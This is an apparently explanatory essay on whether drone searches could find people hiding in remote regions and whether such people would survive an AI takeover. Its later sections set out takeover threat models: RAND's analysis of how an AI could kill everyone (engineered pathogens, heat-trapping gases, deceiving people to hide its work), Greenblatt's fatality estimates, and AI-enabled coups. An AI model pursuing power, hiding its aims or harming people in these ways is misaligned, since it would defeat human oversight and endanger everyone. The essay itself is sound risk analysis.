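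The search for Dezi Freeman had far more resources and much less time. On 26 August 2025 he shot dead two police officers at Porepunkah, in Victoria, Australia, and fled into the forest of Mount Buffalo. International Business Times UK's *Who Is Dezi Freeman?* (2026) calls the search the largest tactical police operation in Victoria's history. Searchers covered more than 40 square kilometres, including caves and old mineshafts, and police offered A$1 million for information. A five-day search with drones and cadaver dogs found nothing, and by February investigators thought he was dead.

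A tip-off led police to a rural property near the New South Wales border on 30 March 2026, where they shot Freeman after a three-hour standoff. The Queenslander's *Cross-border Freeman investigation leads arrests* (2026) estimates that the property was about 150 km from Porepunkah. Nobody has publicly established when he left the mountains, so the drones may have spent months searching a forest he had already left. On 1 December 2026 police arrested eight people they accuse of helping him, and all eight remained in custody according to Wangaratta Chronicle's *Trail of alleged hiding places, assistance to cop killer Dezi Freeman revealed*.

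### Armed groups and families

An armed group has to do many things that expose it. It recruits strangers, moves weapons, sends orders and fights. A family in hiding can avoid most of these, and there are fewer people to make a mistake. Suppose that each person has a 1 in 100,000 chance on any day of giving the hiding place away, whether by using a phone, meeting a stranger or changing sides. The chance that *n* people get through *t* days without doing so is

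chance of staying hidden = (1 − 0.00001)<sup>*nt*</sup>

A family of four would have a 94 percent chance of lasting four years, while a group of 500 would have a 16 percent chance of lasting one. These figures rest on an invented daily risk, and an armed group can survive losing a camp, which a family usually can't. Still, the calculation suggests why rebel armies leak information that families don't, and why Kony's followers became harder to catch as they became fewer and quieter.

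Families have their own weaknesses. Phillips and his children needed supplies, some of which he stole. The Siriono and the hiding villages of the Karen show how much else people may have to give up. Even a drone that never finds a family can keep it from lighting a fire on a cold night or clearing a field, and few people can live for long without either.

The available cases are a poor sample. Governments publicise campaigns that worked, and researchers study conflicts with thousands of recorded attacks. A failed search for six people in a forest seldom leaves more than a police file, and people who hide so well that nobody looks for them leave no record. Other cases make hiding look easier than it is. Phillips and Freeman became famous because they stayed free for so long, but police catch most fugitives much sooner.

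Rules also limited the searchers in both manhunts. New Zealand police wanted the children alive, and the inquiry faulted them for waiting too long to seek surveillance warrants. Villagers in Waziristan had no such protection from American drones. A state willing to kill the people it was looking for, or their neighbours, could act on much weaker evidence than a clear picture of a face.

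## Could automated search and enforcement cover every refuge?

The search for Dezi Freeman covered about 40 square kilometres. Scott's Zomia is more than 60,000 times larger, yet ten thousand drones could in theory search all of it in about two weeks if the ground were open, not counting the time needed to check false alarms. In dense forest, the search would take most of a year or longer. A government that found everyone would still need a way to make them obey.

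### Koopman's formula

Search theory dates from the Second World War, when a US Navy research group wanted a better way to find enemy submarines, as *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) recounts. Bernard Koopman, who worked on the problem, derived the chance that a searcher moving at random over an area will find someone there:

chance of finding = 1 − e<sup>−*Wvt*/*A*</sup>

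*A* is the area, *v* the searcher's speed and *t* the total search time. *W* is the sweep width, which is the width of the strip searched, reduced to account for missed targets. A drone that spots half the people in a strip 200 metres wide has a sweep width of 100 metres. *Modelling Maritime SAR Effective Sweep Widths for Helicopters in VDM* (2023) explains that a sensor can miss people because of its own faults or because something is in the way.

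Koopman derived the formula by cutting the flight path into *n* short pieces. Each piece has a *Wvt*/*nA* chance of passing over the person, so the chance that every piece misses is (1 − *Wvt*/*nA*)<sup>*n*</sup>. As *n* grows, this approaches e<sup>−*Wvt*/*A*</sup>.

The derivation assumes that the person is equally likely to be anywhere, that the pieces of the path fall independently of one another, and that the searcher always sees someone inside the strip and never sees anyone outside it. Shubert (1975), in *Modeling a Random Search*, objects that no aircraft can fly such a path, because each piece has to start where the last one ended. He modelled a searcher who wanders randomly back and forth along a line. In his model, doubling the length of the line roughly quadruples the average search time, because the searcher keeps covering the same ground.

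Drones can avoid this by flying in parallel lanes. If the person stays still and the drone misses nothing in its strip, it is certain to find them in the time that random search takes to reach a 63 percent chance. But someone who moves can walk into a lane that the drone has already searched. In the late 1970s the mathematician Shmuel Gal solved a game in which one player hunts another in a dark room. The hider does best by going to a random spot, staying there for a time neither too short nor too long, and then moving to another. This strategy removes the advantage of lanes, and the searcher does about as well as Koopman's formula predicts. A family on foot could not cross Zomia at will, so drones flying in lanes would probably do better against them than the formula predicts, but not as well as against someone who stays still.

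### How long would Zomia take?

With a sweep width of 100 metres and a speed of 50 km/h, one aircraft covers 5 square kilometres an hour. Searching Zomia's 2.5 million square kilometres would take 500,000 flight hours for a 63 percent chance of finding a given person, and 1.5 million for a 95 percent chance. Ten thousand drones flying ten hours a day would reach those totals in 5 and 15 days.

A sweep width of 100 metres is generous for hill forest. *From Forecast to Action* (2025), a study of searching for drifting objects at sea, gives a drone a detection radius of 100 metres, or a strip 200 metres wide, but at sea no trees block the view. In the earlier calculation for dense tropical forest, only 5 percent of straight-down sight lines reached the ground. If a drone gets one look at each spot, that reduces a sweep width of 100 metres to 5 metres.

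To find small targets, a drone must also fly low and keep its lanes close together. *HEROIC* (2026), a system for teams of searching robots, requires a target to span at least 30 pixels and sets the lane spacing to three-quarters of the maximum distance at which the target does so. With the thermal camera described earlier, a person 1.7 metres tall lying on the ground spans 30 pixels from about 30 metres away, so the lanes would be about 23 metres apart.

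The table applies Koopman's formula to the same fleet. The last row uses the speed of the drone that Bimber's group flew over forest near Linz, and a sweep width based on its camera and detection rate.

| Search conditions | Sweep width | Speed | Area per flight hour | Days for 63% | Days for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground | 100 m | 50 km/h | 5 sq km | 5 | 15 |
| Thin forest | 30 m | 50 km/h | 1.5 sq km | 17 | 50 |
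| Dense canopy, one look | 5 m | 50 km/h | 0.25 sq km | 100 | 300 |
| The Linz method | 30 m | 3.6 km/h | 0.11 sq km | 230 | 690 |

The Linz group measured its detection rate in cool Austrian forest, so the last row is probably optimistic for the tropics. All these times would be longer in mountains. *Model predictive altitude and velocity control* (2024), which simulates several drones searching hilly ground, sets the chance of detection to zero wherever the land blocks the camera's view.

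Finding one person is also easier than finding everyone. If a thousand families were hiding separately, a search with a 95 percent chance of finding each one would leave about fifty free. Reducing the expected number still free to below one would take about 35 days over open ground and nearly two years under dense canopy. Even these times assume that each pass has an independent chance of finding a family, but a rock overhang might hide a family from every drone that passes.

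A searcher could save time by starting with likely places. If everyone had to live near water, and land near water made up a fifth of Zomia, searching only that land would cut the flying time by four-fifths. But if the searcher guesses badly about where people are likely to be, the real chance of finding them can be much lower than the searcher's estimate.

### Who checks the false alarms?

People would also have to check what the drones detect. Suppose the drones raise one false alarm per square kilometre and each takes a person five minutes to check. Checking the false alarms from a single pass over Zomia would then take about 208,000 hours. To keep up with a five-day sweep, a government would need about 5,200 people working eight hours a day.

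Real searches suggest that one false alarm per square kilometre is too low an estimate. The Linz drone raised one in six hectares, or about 17 per square kilometre, and the volunteers who studied the Weitefeld photographs left police with about 24 objects per square kilometre to check. At 20 per square kilometre, checking would take more than 4 million hours, over eight times as long as the flying. This assumes five minutes per check, which might be enough to look at a picture again but not to send a patrol.

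The checkers would also find very few people. If a thousand people were hiding in an otherwise empty Zomia, the first open-ground pass would detect about 630 of them and raise 2.5 million false alarms, or about one person in every 4,000 alarms. If a second program rejected 99 percent of the false alarms and wrongly rejected 10 percent of the people detected, about 25,600 alarms would remain, which people could check in some 2,100 hours. This would cut the work to about one percent of what it was, but it would miss 63 people whom the drones had already photographed.

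Researchers are already building this step. In *HEROIC*, a model that handles both images and text checks what the first detector has flagged. But even a better program can't find a person who never appeared in the images. *HEROIC* also has a setting for targets too small for the aircraft to see well even from its lowest height. There, the aerial sweep produces only false positives, and the system gives the robots other roles.

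Zomia also has many inhabitants. Scott put its minority population alone at about 100 million, or 40 people per square kilometre. A drone looking for fugitives would constantly find farmers, and a government would have to identify them. Spending five minutes on each resident would take more than 8 million hours. Classification software could help only if it had faces, phone records or a census to compare people with, and refuges have always lacked such records.

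### The drones of 2025 and 2026

Ten thousand drones is no longer a large number. Ukraine built at least 4 million in 2025, or nearly 11,000 a day, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026*. It built 800,000 in 2023. Kyiv Post (2026) reports that most independent estimates for 2026 are between 5 and 6 million. President Zelensky claimed a much higher figure in July, 10 million a year, according to Struck-Feshchenko's *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (2026). Even 5 million a year would be enough to replace a fleet of ten thousand every day.

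Money limits production too. In June 2025, Zelensky said Ukraine could make about 8 million unmanned systems a year but could not afford to, according to Janes.

Most of these machines are poorly suited to searching a mountain range. Many are first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through a headset and which cost $300 to $400 each, according to Just Security. A small drone that flies for 20 minutes on one battery would need thirty flights to spend ten hours in the air, so the fleet would use 300,000 charged batteries a day. At 50 km/h, each drone could fly only about 8 km from its launch site before turning back, and covering Zomia would take more than 12,000 launch sites. Larger winged drones can fly for many hours and would need far fewer sites, but they cost much more.

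The war in Ukraine also gives some idea of how much ground a huge drone force can control. RBC-Ukraine (2026) quotes a deputy defence minister as saying that drones had created a strike zone up to 20 km deep, which Ukraine hoped to extend to 100 km. Along a front of roughly 1,000 km, a 20 km zone covers 20,000 square kilometres, less than one percent of Zomia. Soldiers still cross it, though the Ukrainian serviceman Yegor Firsov says in UA.NEWS's *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026) that Russian assault groups have shrunk from dozens of men to a few. However, Ukraine's drones face an army that shoots them down and jams them, which hidden farmers could not easily do.

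Firsov also describes commanders following enemy movements on screens, so people still do much of the watching, though that may change soon. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) mentions a British agreement to use Ukrainian battlefield data to develop AI drone swarms.

### Finding people and ruling them

A drone picture shows where someone was when the drone passed. If soldiers arrive two hours later, a person walking at 3 km/h could be anywhere within 6 km, an area of 113 square kilometres. One aircraft with a 100-metre sweep width would need about 23 hours to search that area for a 63 percent chance of finding the person again, and the area would grow as the person kept walking. A search is therefore of little use without another drone to follow the person or a force close enough to act.

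An armed drone removes the delay for a government that is willing to kill, but it helps much less if the government wants taxes or workers. Someone or something still has to collect the grain and carry it down a track as steep as it was for Ainslie's mules. Arrests are also difficult, as the New Zealand police found with Phillips. Automation would therefore help a government kill people or drive them out before it helped to govern them.

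Earlier conquerors needed many people to hold what they took. The French used about 23,000 men in 1932 to subdue an unconquered area of 15,300 square kilometres in the High Atlas. At the same density, Zomia would need 3.8 million. Flying over every part of Zomia once a day, at the open-ground rate, would take 50,000 drones. If each drone needed an hour of repair for every 20 hours in the air, about 3,100 mechanics could maintain the fleet. The drone force would not do the same job as the French, who were fighting and occupying villages. But a ruler who relied on so few people could pay them very well and watch them closely.

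The people older states relied on could also refuse, as the Saamaka did when Suriname wanted help against the Boni. Each refusal made people in a refuge a little safer, and they would lose that protection if states relied instead on software that obeys its owner.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who writes about threats to civilisation, described a possible system of complete surveillance while asking how a society could stop individuals from using a weapon of mass destruction. Everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, software would classify what the wearer was doing, and human officers would review anything suspicious. He calculated that if the system cost $140 per person a year, covering the whole world would take less than one percent of global income. He acknowledged that it could protect despots and deprive people of "refuge in anonymity".

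People in a refuge would have no tags, but the system could still hurt them by monitoring everyone they dealt with, including the kind of traders who supplied the Maroons. If every shopkeeper wore a camera, a stranger without a tag could not buy salt unnoticed. A government might then close a refuge without searching it, by cutting off whatever its people could not make themselves.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make a related argument about coups. Anyone seizing power has needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who could stop the attempt if enough of them refused. AI systems that did their work could remove that check, particularly if the systems were built to be loyal to one person or if only a small group had access to the best ones. The same argument applies to a campaign against a refuge. A president could use drones to bomb villages without the risk of mutiny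 that comes with sending conscripts.

The economist Bryan Caplan asked whether totalitarian rule could become permanent. In his summary on Econlib (2005), he argued that such regimes have depended on finding reliable successors. While freer countries exist, a regime has to expose its future leaders to outside influences or fall behind its rivals. He therefore saw the main dangers as movement towards a world government and technology that solves the succession problem. In *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter published in 2008 and quoted by Econlib (2008), he gave a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand.

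*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a review by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, updates Caplan's concern to account for AI. It suggests that autonomous weapons could give one person control of an army, and that an AI system could keep pursuing a dictator's goals after their death. A simplified calculation puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below one percent. Both numbers are little more than guesses, but the ways AI could support a dictatorship don't depend on them.

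A ruler who replaced people with machines would also have to trust the software and the few engineers who could change it. A fault in shared software could do more damage than one soldier deserting with his rifle, because it could disable every drone at once or turn the fleet against its owner.

### What could still stop the drones?

The total energy needed would be a minor obstacle. If a small winged drone uses 200 watts in flight, a daily sweep of Zomia over open ground would need about 100 megawatt-hours, an average of just over 4 megawatts. One large wind turbine can produce that much at full power. It would be harder to get power, spare parts and repairs to thousands of sites in the hills, where people could sabotage them.

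The monsoon that kept Burmese armies at home would also ground many small drones, and cloud and wet leaves would make the remaining flights less useful. A ruler could wait for the dry season, but people would have months to move and grow food. Jamming, which is harder for farmers to use than the cover of bad weather, can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot or confuse its satellite navigation. It would do less against a drone that recognised the ground below and made its own decisions.

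Flights cannot find people who are underground, because the sweep width in the formula falls to zero. If a tenth of the people in hiding never came out, no number of flights could find more than 90 percent. But hardly anyone can live like that, because people have to fetch water and food. Cheap cameras could watch springs and paths for months, so caves would protect people mainly from short searches.

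Rival powers may be the biggest obstacle. Zomia lies across at least six countries, and a drone fleet that crossed a border without permission would risk being shot down. By early 2026 Ukrainian firms were making up to 1,000 interceptor drones a day, and in February these accounted for 70 percent of the Shahed attack drones brought down around Kyiv, according to Just Security. A slow surveillance drone would be an easier target than a Shahed. Borders sheltered the Hmong, the PKK and Kony, and a border can still protect people after they have been found on camera, as long as the government on their side of it wants to keep the drones out.

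## Would people in remote places survive an AI takeover?

In an AI takeover, misaligned AI systems (ones pursuing goals their developers and users did not intend) would seize effectively all power from humans, leaving no rival government to shelter people behind its border. Today's systems could not cause such a loss of control, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, as cited in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). The evidence on what would happen to remote places is therefore limited to forecasts, physical calculations and comparisons with earlier conquerors.

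### Why forecasters expected survivors

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It brought together 80 superforecasters, who had good records on short-range questions, and 89 experts. They argued in teams about threats to humanity and revised their forecasts. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or cut the world's population below 5,000, by 2100. The median was 0.38 percent among superforecasters and 3 percent among AI experts. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives medians of 1 and 6 percent for extinction from any cause.

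Several teams thought killing everyone would be extremely hard and mostly pointless. One forecaster noted that about two million people live in the Sahara. Another compared people in places like Papua New Guinea to raccoons, which humans have no reason to exterminate. A third doubted that even an AI devoted to making paperclips would search every small island and jungle village for raw material. The superforecasters' median estimates were 2.13 percent for an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity and 0.38 percent for one that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. The ratio of these medians is only a rough guide, but it suggests that they expected more than four in five AI catastrophes to leave at least 5,000 survivors.

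These figures aren't the odds of surviving a takeover, because they include the chance that no AI capable of one exists by 2100. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked people to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply, or to change the economy as much, had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 from 0.225 to 1 percent, and gave 3 percent by 2200. The experts raised theirs from 2 to 6 percent, and gave 7 percent by 2200. The institute still didn't ask either group to assume that the AI took over.

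Later results haven't shown which group to trust. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a newer panel answered different questions, about AI's overall impact and the arrival of human-level AI. Estimates of very small probabilities also depend heavily on how researchers ask for them. The public's median estimate of extinction risk was 5 percent in one version of a question and 1 in 15 million in another.

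### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

In May 2025, RAND, an American research organisation, published a report on whether AI could cause human extinction. The lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team of three hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to prove themselves wrong. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone using nuclear weapons, disease or climate change, not whether it would want to.

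They thought nuclear weapons would not kill everyone. The world has more than 12,000 warheads, but people are too spread out for all of them to be targets, and there aren't enough warheads to make all farmland radioactive. Some people would probably survive a nuclear winter too.

Disease was more dangerous. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, but the team thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens with a death rate close to 100 percent. An AI could then release it in many places at once. The main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves when they learned of the pandemic, because the AI would have to infect them or kill them some other way. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the report's conclusion that the researchers could not rule this scenario out.

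Isolation protects people from disease only until someone brings it in, as the Nahua of Peru found after contact with outsiders. A drone carrying an engineered virus might need to reach a village only once. Searching every forest would be slow, but a power that controlled the world's factories would have the resources to do it.

Remoteness would not protect anyone from the third method, which is to release industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. The RAND team calculated that a few hundred megatons of these gases, less than the weight of plastic people make in a year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. They accepted that this might disprove their hypothesis, although they were unsure what an AI would contribute to releasing the gases.

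According to the team, an AI would need four things to cause extinction by any of these means:

- the goal of causing extinction;
- control over the necessary physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing;
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

An AI that still needed human engineers to keep its power stations running could destroy itself by killing those engineers. If the power stations stopped before the AI had reached the last villages, those villages would outlast it.

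### Time and industry

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that warns about threats to humanity, objected that RAND should have started with how an AI could take power, since conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. An AI could likewise take power by killing few people or none, and then have as long as it liked to kill everyone else. The difficulties RAND raised about speed and secrecy would then matter much less.

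The Rotterdam example applies less well to the hills, because the Dutch had commanders who could surrender for the whole country and peoples such as the Kachin did not. But an AI that already had the cities and factories might not care whether the hills surrendered. Over unlimited time, a small yearly risk also becomes a large one. If a valley had a 1 percent chance of being cleared each year, it would have a 37 percent chance of lasting a century and less than a 1 percent chance of lasting five centuries. This calculation doesn't explain why an AI would bother to clear the valley, though, and the raccoon argument still applies to an AI with no use for the place.

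AISafety.info's *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* argues that people in remote places could die even if the AI were not hostile to them. A superintelligent AI in full control could expand its industry much faster than any human economy has grown. It might cover the land with power stations and data centres, heat the planet with their waste heat, or take the Earth apart for materials. People who had escaped every weapon would die because their surroundings had become uninhabitable. One team in the tournament had imagined a similar scenario, in which an AI removed oxygen from the air to stop metal corroding.

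A rough calculation shows why a remote valley would be no safer than a city. People now use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts (trillion watts), nearly all of which ends up as heat. If an AI's industry started at that level and doubled its energy use ten times, it would release about 20,000 terawatts:

20 × 2<sup>10</sup> ÷ 510 million sq km ≈ 40 watts per square metre

That is roughly ten times the extra heating from a doubling of carbon dioxide, and winds and oceans would spread it around the world. With a doubling every two years, it would take twenty years.

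The calculation assumes that the energy comes from sources such as nuclear fusion. Solar panels would add much less heat, because the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway. An AI could also build in space, and one forecaster in the tournament asked why it would confine itself to Earth when space has far more resources. AISafety.info accepts that people might survive if the AI cared about them even slightly.

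### How a small motive could save people

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, guesses in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) that a takeover would have about a 25 percent chance of killing everyone within 300 years, and that on average it would kill about half of the people now alive. He counts people as dead if an AI turns them into very different people without their consent. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

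He thinks most of the extinction risk comes from industrial growth, which would kill everyone by default if the AI had no reason to prevent it. But he estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month. The AI would then lose less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach in space. If human survival made up one millionth of what the AI valued, saving people would be worth at least a thousand times more to it than the resources it gave up.

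Greenblatt puts the chance of at least a small motive of this kind at about 85 percent. It might come from the AI's training, or from bargains with other civilisations that cared about humans. He allows a 20 percent chance that a small motive would not be enough. The AI might be too impatient to accept even a month's delay, or several AIs might be racing each other. It might also simply never get round to such a minor aim. The chance that a small motive exists and is enough is therefore

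0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

That leaves a 32 percent chance that industry kills a large share of humanity. Greenblatt lowers this to about 25 percent, because the AI might care about people much more than slightly or might not want to expand quickly. He thinks 15 of those 25 percentage points are the chance that everyone dies, but doesn't show how he arrived at the split.

He then adds a 4 percent chance of extinction because the AI actively wants to kill or transform people. If industry has not already killed everyone, he gives a further 5 percent chance that the AI does so while taking power or securing it. Together these come to about 24 percent, which he rounds to 25. In the cases where humanity survives, he expects about 35 percent of people to die, so the average share of deaths is

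0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

This average covers outcomes ranging from almost no deaths to near extinction, so it isn't a prediction that half of humanity would survive.

The result depends most on the first number, the chance that the AI cares even a little about people, and nobody has evidence that could settle what it is. A commenter on the post agreed with much of the reasoning but put this chance at no more than 10 to 15 percent. Using 12.5 percent instead of 85 lowers the product from 0.68 to 0.10 and makes industry about 90 percent likely to kill most people. The commenter argued that training good enough to make an AI care about actual people would probably have prevented the takeover too. A cruder version of the same goal might be satisfied by simulated humans who praised the AI all day.

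Where people live barely figures in Greenblatt's calculation. Remoteness could help during the takeover itself, since an AI trying to prevent resistance would presumably attack armies and cities before hill villages. Once the AI's industry was growing, its motives would matter far more than the terrain. Greenblatt suggests that an AI with only a slight wish to keep humans alive might boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter.

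### Conquerors who need no subjects

Most refuges in history protected people from rulers who wanted them alive. A Burmese king's gain from a valley came largely from its inhabitants, so killing them all would have destroyed most of its value to him. People could therefore make themselves not worth rounding up by being poor, scattered and hard to count.

An AI with enough robots would gain nothing from the labour of people in remote places. That would protect them only if the AI also had no use for their land and did not see them as a threat.

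| What the stronger power wants | An earlier case | How far being poor and scattered protects people |
|---|---|---|
| Workers and taxes | Burmese kings and the hill villages | Well, because collecting them costs more than they yield |
| Security against an enemy | The Qing and the Dzungars | Only if they seem harmless |
| Land, water or minerals | The dam that flooded Saamaka land in Suriname | Hardly at all |
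| Nothing in the place | Augustus and Britain | Well, until the ruler's interests change |

The Saamaka are the closest parallel to AISafety.info's argument, because the reservoir could flood their villages without anyone having to hunt for them. The dam's builders at least belonged to a society with courts and newspapers. The Dzungars are a warning because the Qing destroyed them at great expense, for security reasons that had little to do with revenue. A few hundred swidden farmers would threaten an AI far less than Dzungar cavalry threatened Beijing, so the forecasters' raccoon comparison seems reasonable in this respect.

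Until robots could run mines, power stations and chip factories, an AI would need human workers and, like a king, would have reason to keep them alive and within reach. Greenblatt also thinks that avoiding deaths could help an AI keep human allies during a transition. In those years, people might flee forced work as farmers once fled the king of Pegu. The AI would probably want technicians more than hill farmers, so people already living in remote places might attract little attention. Once machines could do the work, people's usefulness would no longer protect them.

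### Staying alive, staying free and rebuilding

People often use "doom" for several of these outcomes. Axios notes that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. After the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together sceptics of AI risk and people who were worried about it. Their estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI differed by about 20 percentage points. They were closer on the chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within a thousand years. The sceptics' median was 30 percent and the worried group's was 40 percent.

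Survivors might be free in the sense that mattered to Scott's hill peoples, with nobody taxing or commanding them. They might also live in something more like a nature reserve, on terms they had no part in setting. India leaves the North Sentinel islanders alone, but the islanders did not negotiate that policy and could not enforce it. People who depended on an AI's slight preference for their survival would be in the same position, but with no Indigenous organisations or courts to argue for them.

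80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* introduces Rodriguez as perhaps the person who has spent the most time on whether a small number of survivors could recover. In a study of three imagined catastrophes, she judged extinction within a generation "exceedingly unlikely" if half of humanity died and "very unlikely" if 90 percent did, even with ruined infrastructure and a nuclear winter. If 99.99 percent died, leaving 800,000 people, she still thought it "fairly unlikely". She thought extinction would become more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors. The tournament's limit of 5,000 is below that range, so a world with 6,000 people left would not have counted as extinct, although Rodriguez would expect it to die out.

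She gives two main reasons for optimism, one of which is that many people already have the skills needed to survive. Between one and two billion people farm for subsistence, and she expects more than 50 million of them to be able to carry on without global trade or power grids. City people who fled to the wilderness would do much worse without help. The hundred-odd men of the Franklin expedition starved and fell ill in the Arctic, where Inuit hunters lived well. Survivors of a collapse would have an advantage over those explorers, because leftover food, tools and books could keep some of them alive while they learned.

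Her other reason is that survivors would live in many separate groups. Suppose that eight million survivors formed 800 groups of 10,000, and that each group had a 99 percent chance of dying out. If their fates were independent, the chance of losing all of them would be

0.99<sup>800</sup> ≈ 0.0003

or about 1 in 3,000. Rodriguez warns that the true figure would be higher if the same things threatened every group. That is a modest correction for droughts and local epidemics, but an AI in control of the planet could threaten them all at once. If there were a 20 percent chance that it overheated the Earth or hunted down every group, the risk of extinction would be at least 20 percent however many groups there were.

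The catastrophes she considers also end, which would let survivors regroup. She thinks a population needs only 100 to 1,000 people to remain genetically healthy, and that smaller bands would find one another. If 800,000 survivors lived in bands of ten, each band would have to cross an area about the size of Oxfordshire to meet another. She expects fear of disease or violence to keep bands apart for years or decades at most, until the danger faded and the benefits of trade and company outweighed it. People hiding from an AI would have reason to stay apart for as long as the AI lasted. Falling below the minimum would not necessarily doom them, since today's ten million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. But the descendants of those 350 were free to multiply, and people in hiding might not be.

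Rodriguez explicitly left out permanent stagnation and lasting dystopia, the outcomes most likely to follow if the AI stayed in power. AISafety.info concedes that an AI might ignore remote survivors because they posed no threat, but only until they started to rebuild civilisation. Rebuilding would require larger fields, mines, furnaces and eventually electricity, all of which are easier to see from above than a family under trees.
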